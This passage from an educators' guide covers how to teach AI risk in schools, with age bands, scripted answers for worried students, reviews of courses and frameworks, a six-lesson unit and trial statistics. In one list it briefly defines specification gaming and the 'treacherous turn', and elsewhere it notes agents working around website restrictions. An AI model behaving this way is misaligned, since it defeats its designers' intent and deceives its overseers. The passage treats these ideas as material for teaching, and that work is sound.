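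A teacher can describe what people are doing about a risk without predicting that they will succeed. A worried student may find it helpful to hear that outside testers look for dangerous abilities before some models are released, and also that they can't test everything. A student who has weighed the evidence and remains pessimistic should not lose marks for it, and nobody should have to end an essay on a hopeful note.

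Civic action needs similar care. Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* complained that some fifty teaching guides all fitted into "a very thin slice of the political spectrum". That complaint would be fair if the only action an AI unit offered were a letter demanding a pause. Callum should be able to write to his representative against an approval rule while Ines writes in favour of one, and a third student should be free not to write. The teacher should also tell students that one letter rarely changes a law.

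### Choices by age

There is little evidence about children under 11. In several of the nuclear surveys that Schell reviews, fear peaked at about 12, possibly because children of that age have begun to imagine other people's suffering but haven't yet learned to cope with it. That is a reason for caution in the first years of secondary school. The rest of the table is judgment that nobody has tested.

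| Age | What to name | Time on catastrophe | Responses to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | AI makes mistakes, and people can use it to fake pictures and voices | None planned, but answer a child who asks | Checking, and telling an adult |
| 11–13 | Scams, fake images, schoolwork and jobs, and that experts disagree about whether people could lose control of AI | About 15 minutes in a whole unit | Reporting a fake image, helping to write the school's rules on AI |
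| 14–15 | All the main kinds of risk, including extinction | One lesson in a unit of about ten | Writing to a representative on either side, meeting someone who tests software |
| 16–18 | The full arguments, the expert estimates and their weaknesses | Two or three lessons, including the four-step table | Answering a public consultation, careers in AI research, security, medicine, law or journalism |

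Teachers should never leave catastrophe for the last ten minutes of a lesson, when there is no time for questions, and should preferably avoid Friday afternoons. Parents should know the date and see the readings beforehand. Teachers should discuss careers without pressure, because a 16-year-old who hears that the world needs her to work on AI safety may feel obliged to do so, even though she could choose another career, such as nursing.

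Most worried students need somebody to talk to rather than treatment. The young people in *Understanding youths’ concerns about climate change* ranged from feeling no anxiety to losing sleep and feeling low. A teacher should refer a student to the school counsellor if fear disturbs her sleep, eating, friendships or schoolwork for more than about two weeks, or if she stops planning for the future because she sees no point. If a student talks about harming herself or not wanting to live, the teacher should stay with her and bring in the school's safeguarding lead or an emergency service at once, whether or not AI is the real cause.

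### When a student asks whether everyone will die

For a class of 14-year-olds, a teacher could say something like this:

> Nobody knows for certain. Most AI researchers who've been asked think it probably won't happen. Some think there's a real danger, and people are working on ways to prevent it, though they don't all agree on what would help. It's all right to find that worrying or not to. What made you ask? If you'd rather not say in front of everyone, you can come and find me at the end.

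The teacher starts with the answer, because a frightened student may not listen to anything else before hearing it. She doesn't promise that everyone will be fine, since the student may soon read that some experts disagree. She also reports what researchers think instead of giving her own view, so she can say the same thing at any point in the unit.

One 16-year-old in *Understanding youths’ concerns about climate change* remembered believing in middle school that she would die within a few years unless she went vegan. A student who asks about AI may likewise have a date for disaster in mind from a video. The teacher can tell her that such dates are guesses, and that several confident predictions about AI have already failed. If she only wants to know whether it is still worth revising for a test, the teacher can tell her that it is.

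A nine-year-old needs something shorter:

> Some grown-ups worry that very clever computers could get out of control one day. That hasn't happened, and lots of people are working to stop it. It isn't your job to fix it. Where did you hear about it?

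## Building a unit and testing whether judgment improved

A teacher covering AI risk has to fit the discussions, readings and forecasts into a few lessons in a crowded year, and she needs a way to find out whether students' judgment has improved. Official guidance only partly helps, because it is mostly about using AI well.

### What schools teach now

*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools from the OECD and European Union, is the closest thing to an international syllabus, though countries are not required to adopt it. According to the OECD and European Commission, more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on a draft before the final version appeared in June 2026. The framework lists 19 competences under four headings: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it.

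None of the 19 competences covers alignment or loss of control. In one, students judge whether a particular use of AI "aligns with ethical principles and human values", but this concerns how people use a system, not whether the system pursues the aims they intended. Its sample activities include discussing advertisements based on browsing history and AI images that imitate artists. Elsewhere, students discuss when a person should override a self-driving car, on the assumption that the person can.

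The framework also lists what students should know. In the German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the list includes that developers may train AI systems by trial and error with rewards, and that society should check and regulate such systems. It cites an earlier International AI Safety Report, but only for the point that some algorithms are hard or impossible to explain.

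A teacher can therefore add alignment without leaving the framework. The coin-collecting agent is a good example of training with rewards. In another activity, students decide what would make a music recommender successful, and the teacher only has to ask, "How could it pass your test and still be bad for listeners?"

Two parts of the framework need more care. It states as fact that AI lacks critical thinking and originality, but AI has helped to prove previously unproved theorems, and experts still disagree about whether models understand anything. One advanced activity also has students explain AI tools through "programmed processes", although language models learn most of their behavior from data.

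UNESCO's framework for students, which the OECD and EU drew on, has four strands: a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and system design. Alignment isn't a strand of its own, but it would fit under either AI techniques or system design.

Tests may influence schools more than frameworks do. In 2029, PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, will run in more than 90 countries and economies and will assess media and AI literacy for the first time. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) gives a first draft of what that assessment will cover. The risks it describes include misinformation, scams, loss of privacy, cyberbullying and dependence on devices. It does not list alignment or loss of control among these risks or the five competences to be tested, though the draft may change.

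The draft does include some useful ideas for tasks. In one, students look at several pieces of online content and decide whether each is safe to accept or there are good reasons to question it. A student who distrusts everything should do badly on this task, and the same should be true of a test about AI risk.

Adults can study alignment in free online courses from BlueDot Impact and the Center for AI Safety, two organisations that work on AI risk. But people choose to take these courses, so good results wouldn't show how the courses would work in a compulsory class of fifteen-year-olds.

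### What three courses found

In schools, "AI safety" often means something other than alignment. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students*, evaluated a one-day workshop at three government schools in New South Wales. Its AI safety lesson covered deepfakes, misinformation and personal data, though some students had a lesson on careers instead. Deepfakes were a sensible topic because, before the workshop, 82 percent of the students had seen one, but only 34 percent were confident they would know what to do if somebody made a deepfake of them.

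The researchers surveyed 205 students before the workshop and 163 afterwards. Students rated their own knowledge of AI higher after the workshop, and the share who said that Netflix uses AI rose from 38.5 to 65.6 percent. The share who said that a calculator uses AI hardly changed (28.8 to 30.1 percent). The calculator result is the most convincing part of the study, because students who had only learned to answer "yes, that's AI" would have said it about calculators too.

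The other results are harder to interpret. Most were students' ratings of themselves, and there was no comparison group. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match a student's two answers, and 35 students at one school didn't hand in the second survey. An average can rise just because some students are missing. Suppose a class of 25 averages 60 percent on a test, and the five weakest students, who averaged 40, miss the second one. If everyone else scores the same as before, the class average still rises to 65. Two of the five researchers also belonged to the organisation that runs the workshops.

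*The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Biswas, Fussell and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Texas at Austin course with 14 weekly lectures in autumn 2023, including one called "AI Alignment and Existential Threats". Of the 788 people who signed up, 132 were undergraduates taking the course for credit, and most of the rest were university staff and graduate students.

At the end of the course, about 150 participants rated their current abilities and what they thought their abilities had been beforehand. All ten ratings rose, by between 0.97 and 1.37 points on a five-point scale. Agreement with "I can evaluate news stories about AI" rose by 1.19. Asking for both ratings at the end makes sense because beginners may not know enough to realise how little they know. But people who have spent 14 weeks on a course also have a reason to remember knowing less than they did. Giving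 them a news story to evaluate would have been a better test. None of the ten statements mentioned alignment, so the survey can't show what the alignment lecture achieved.

The Texas course is more useful as a guide to choosing readings. Half of the participants found the readings difficult, compared with 30 percent for the lectures. For the next version, the instructors replaced several journal articles with blog posts and news stories.

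The third course used a game. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, describes an introductory AI course for 46 students at the University of Washington Bothell. In the first week they played Universal Paperclips, a browser game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips and ends up using the whole universe as raw material. They then wrote two or three pages in response to five prompts:

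- how the AI's intermediate goals developed, as an example of instrumental convergence
- the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal
- specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose
- the treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong
- whether such an AI could be called evil, or whether its designers are responsible

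The game makes these ideas easy to remember because students do the maximising themselves. But the rules guarantee the disaster, so the game illustrates an argument without giving evidence for it. None of the five prompts is about what the game leaves out. A teacher who uses it should add a sixth: "What did the designer have to assume to make the game end this way, and which of those assumptions would Narayanan and Kapoor reject?" Pisan makes no claims about what students learned.

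### A six-lesson unit

This unit is for students aged about 15 to 17, in lessons of an hour. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Lesson | Aim | Activity | Material | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What do we think now? | Record students' starting views and separate the kinds of risk | Take a short test and the ten-minute diagnostic task, make five forecasts, then sort news stories into misuse, malfunction, loss of control and wider social change | Test, fact card, eight dated news stories | Private answers and forecasts, kept by the teacher |
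| 2. How can training go wrong? | Explain how a system can do harm without malice | Predict what the coin-collecting agent will do when the coin moves, read a refutation text, then write a scoring rule for another pair to exploit | Description of the experiment, refutation text on malice | A scoring rule, its flaw and a repair |
| 3. What is settled, and who says so? | Tell settled, open and value questions apart, and check a source | Sort eight claims, then trace one by lateral reading | Claims without their answers, equal numbers of sound and unsound sources | One traced claim, with its date and the student's confidence in it |
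| 4. Could people lose control of AI? | Understand two opposing cases | Read one case, explain it to a partner who read the other, then write the case you find less convincing | One page each from Narayanan and Kapoor and from Yudkowsky and Soares, and a half-page from someone in neither camp | About 100 words that an opponent would accept |
| 5. Should governments make companies wait? | Weigh values and facts together | Structured academic controversy on a one-year wait | Fact card and side cards | The group's joint conclusion |
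| 6. What would you change? | Compare confidence with results | Score the forecasts, revise the diagnostic answer and take a second test | Lesson 1 answers, new version of the test | A revised answer that names the evidence behind each change |

In lesson 2, a pair might score a homework helper by how satisfied students say they are. The other pair could point out that the helper would get top marks by doing the homework for them. The first pair might then add a test a week later, taken without the helper, which is a better measure but takes longer. Most students will find that every fix has a drawback, and this teaches them more about alignment than a definition would.

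Lesson 4 is the only one mainly about catastrophe, and it should end with ten minutes for questions. In lesson 1, the teacher should choose forecasting questions that will have answers before lesson 6.

Six weeks after the last lesson, students take a third test lasting about 20 minutes. The teacher should schedule it before the unit starts, because a class can run out of time for even the most important part of a course. Pisan, for example, planned to have his students build a language model from scratch so that they would understand the tool they had to use. When class time ran short, he spent it on team projects and left the model as optional reading.

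Students should write their main pieces of work in class, by hand if possible. Pisan had abolished exams, but when his students designed a fair way to grade a course in which everyone uses AI, most groups brought back some kind of supervised exam.

### A two-lesson version

With only two lessons, it is better to drop whole activities than to rush all of them.

The first lesson starts with a five-minute quiz and then follows the plan for lesson 2, using the coin-collecting agent, the refutation text and a shorter scoring exercise. Students produce one scoring rule and describe its flaw.

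In the second lesson, students spend 15 minutes sorting six claims into settled, open and value questions. They then read half a page from each side on loss of control and write about 80 words making the case they find less convincing. The last ten minutes are for questions.

This two-lesson version leaves out forecasting because few questions would be resolved in time, and it leaves out the controversy exercise because that needs a full hour. Students may stop believing that AI has to be malicious to be dangerous, but two lessons are unlikely to make them better at arguing. Repeating the quiz a month later would show whether the correction lasted.

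### Replacing facts that go out of date

An out-of-date fact can turn a careful lesson into hype or dismissal. Three kinds of fact in the unit age differently. An explanation of how training works should last for years. A report of an event stays true as long as it has a date. A statement about what AI can or can't do now may be false by the end of term. The teacher can follow this rule for statements of the last kind:

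A week before the lesson, teachers can look for a reliable source less than three months old that confirms the statement. If they find one, they can keep the statement and change its date. If they don't, they can put it in the past tense with its original date, or take it out.

In October 2025, the Remote Labor Index reported that the best AI agent completed about one freelance project in forty. That statement is still true because it includes the date. The undated version, "AI agents can do about one freelance project in forty", was a fair summary at the time but was badly wrong 13 months later.

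A teacher who removes an alarming fact should replace it with one that is about as alarming, and do the same with reassuring facts, unless the evidence as a whole has changed. Otherwise, several small updates could tilt the unit to one side without anyone intending it.

Some teachers will have a chatbot draft the new material. Pisan did this for a class exercise and then checked the three references in the draft. One was to a real paper that didn't contain the claim, one was to a real agency that hadn't published the model attributed to it, and he couldn't find the third. Teachers should therefore open every source before the lesson. Pisan's students also endorsed a rule that instructors must solve any AI-generated problem before assigning it. This rule would suit schools just as well.

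### Why average concern is the wrong measure

Asking students before and after the unit how worried they are about AI, as many evaluators would, wouldn't show whether they had learned anything. A change in the average would show that the unit had persuaded them, as Soares's talk persuaded newcomers at Harvard. The average can even stay the same when a lesson has worked very well.

Suppose 24 students estimate what share of the AI experts in Field's survey agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. The actual share was 35 percent.

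| | Before | After a good lesson | After a one-sided talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve students guess | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| The other twelve guess | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Average guess | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Average error | 25 points | 5 points | 30 points |

The average error shows that the good lesson brought both groups closer to the truth, while the talk left the class slightly worse informed than before. An evaluator who looked only at the average guess would conclude that the lesson had done nothing and that the talk had a large effect.

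Teachers should still ask students about worry, in private, because some may need support. Worry can also be a sign of a problem with the assigned readings, which the teacher should review if nearly all students move in the same direction on an open question.

### Four better measures

Factual knowledge is the easiest to test, but the test has to be fair to worried and unworried students alike. Twelve statements would do, three of each of these kinds:

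| | Alarming | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| True | AI agents have worked around restrictions on real websites. | In a 2023 survey, half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 percent or less. |
| False | Most AI researchers think AI will probably cause human extinction. | A language model can only repeat its training data. |

A student who believes every alarming statement and no reassuring one scores six out of twelve, as does a student who does the opposite. Guessing would produce the same score on average. The false statements serve the same purpose as the calculator in the Australian survey.

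The same test can measure calibration. Next to each statement, students write how likely it is to be true, and the teacher calculates the Brier score. If students were 80 percent sure on average and right 60 percent of the time, they were overconfident by 20 points. Twelve statements are too few to judge one student but can give a rough picture of a class. Students may remember the answers, so the teacher needs two versions of the test. Half the class should take version A first and the other half version B, in case one is easier.

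The third measure is whether students can state the opposing case fairly. Before and after the unit, each student writes the best case against her own view on whether an outside body should approve powerful AI systems. The teacher removes names and dates, shuffles the two sets together, and has a colleague score each paper from 0 to 2 with the guide for the diagnostic task. Without the shuffling, a marker who hopes the unit worked may score the later papers more generously. For a stricter check, the teacher can show each paper to a student who holds the view it defends and ask whether that student would sign it.

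Finally, the unit should correct both overestimates and underestimates. The teacher asks students to estimate a few quantities with known values, like the one in the table, and reports results for students who started too high separately from those who started too low. If only the first group improved, the material probably reassures students more than it informs them. But as with the French debaters, extreme first results tend to become less extreme even without teaching, so she needs a comparison class to tell how much of any improvement came from the unit.

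Vargas-Madriz and colleagues also suggest a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, which means being willing to look for evidence against one's own beliefs and to revise them. It would be interesting to include, but students who have spent six lessons hearing that such thinking is good will know which answers sound best, so the opposing cases they write are better evidence of whether their judgment improved.

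### How many classes a trial needs

Suppose the unit improves scores by 0.3 standard deviations, so that an average taught student does better than about 62 percent of untaught students. That is a realistic hope for a short unit. If researchers could assign each student to a group by tossing a coin, the usual formula gives the number they need:

Students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

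The 1.96 sets a 5 percent limit on the chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 if there is one.

But schools teach whole classes, and students in the same class resemble each other. They have the same teacher, hear the same jokes and lose the same lesson to a fire drill. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes, as opposed to between students in the same class. If it is 0.15 and each class has 25 students, the trial needs this many times more students:

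1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

Each group would therefore need 805 students, or 33 classes, bringing the whole trial to 66 classes and about 1,650 students. A class of 25 provides only as much information as five or six independently sampled students.

The answer depends heavily on the intraclass correlation, which nobody has measured for judgment about AI risk.

| Intraclass correlation | Students per group | Classes of 25 per group |
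|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 385 | 16 |
| 0.15 | 805 | 33 |
| 0.25 | 1,225 | 49 |

Larger classes hardly help. With 30 students in each class and a correlation of 0.15, the trial would still need 32 classes per group. Adjusting for a test given before the unit helps much more. If that test correlates at 0.7 with the final test, both for students and for class averages, the requirement falls by roughly half, to 17 classes per group. Researchers should recruit a few extra because some schools will drop out.

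The comparison classes also need worthwhile lessons. If they have none on AI, the trial may show only that students who study AI know more about it. Six ordinary AI literacy lessons on deepfakes, privacy and checking a chatbot's answers would make the comparison more informative. These classes could take the risk unit the following term.

The researchers should name their main measure before they start. Four measures, each tested right after the unit and again six weeks later, give eight chances to find a benefit. If the unit did nothing and the eight results were independent, at least one would still be statistically significant about a third of the time. Calibration in the delayed test is probably the best choice, since it is the closest to judgment and the hardest to fake.

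### What one teacher can find out

A teacher with two classes can't run this trial. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.15, two classes would differ by 0.3 standard deviations or more about six times in ten even if the unit had no effect. If she taught the unit to one class and that class scored higher by that much, she would learn very little about whether the unit works.

She can learn more by giving both classes the unit at different times. She tosses a coin to decide which class takes it in the autumn and which in the new year, and tests both in September, December and March. If each class improves only after its own lessons, a big news story or a general improvement over the year is an unlikely explanation. The March test also shows how much the first class has remembered.

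Some practical details matter more than statistics. Each student should use their own private code on all their tests, so that the teacher can match the answers without knowing whose they are. She should follow up with students who were absent, and compare only students who took both tests. The delayed test should also include an unfamiliar news story about an AI system, to see whether students go back to attributing harm to malice.

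The teacher will often learn more from individual answers than from the averages. Suppose Ines now reads the fact card correctly and is 70 percent sure of her main claim, but six weeks later she again writes that the companies "admitted" their AI can make weapons. The correction didn't last, and the teacher could return to it at the start of the next topic. Suppose Callum still opposes an approval rule but can now explain why irreversible harm might justify a delay. An attitude survey would record no change, although he has learned what the unit was meant to teach.

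If half the class misses the same question, the teacher should first check whether it is badly worded or out of date. If most of the wrong answers are too alarming, or most are too reassuring, she should suspect that her materials are slanted before she blames the students.

She can also share the tests and the results, including disappointing ones. Thirty-three teachers with two classes each would have enough classes for the trial if they all used the same tests and each tossed a coin to decide which class goes first.
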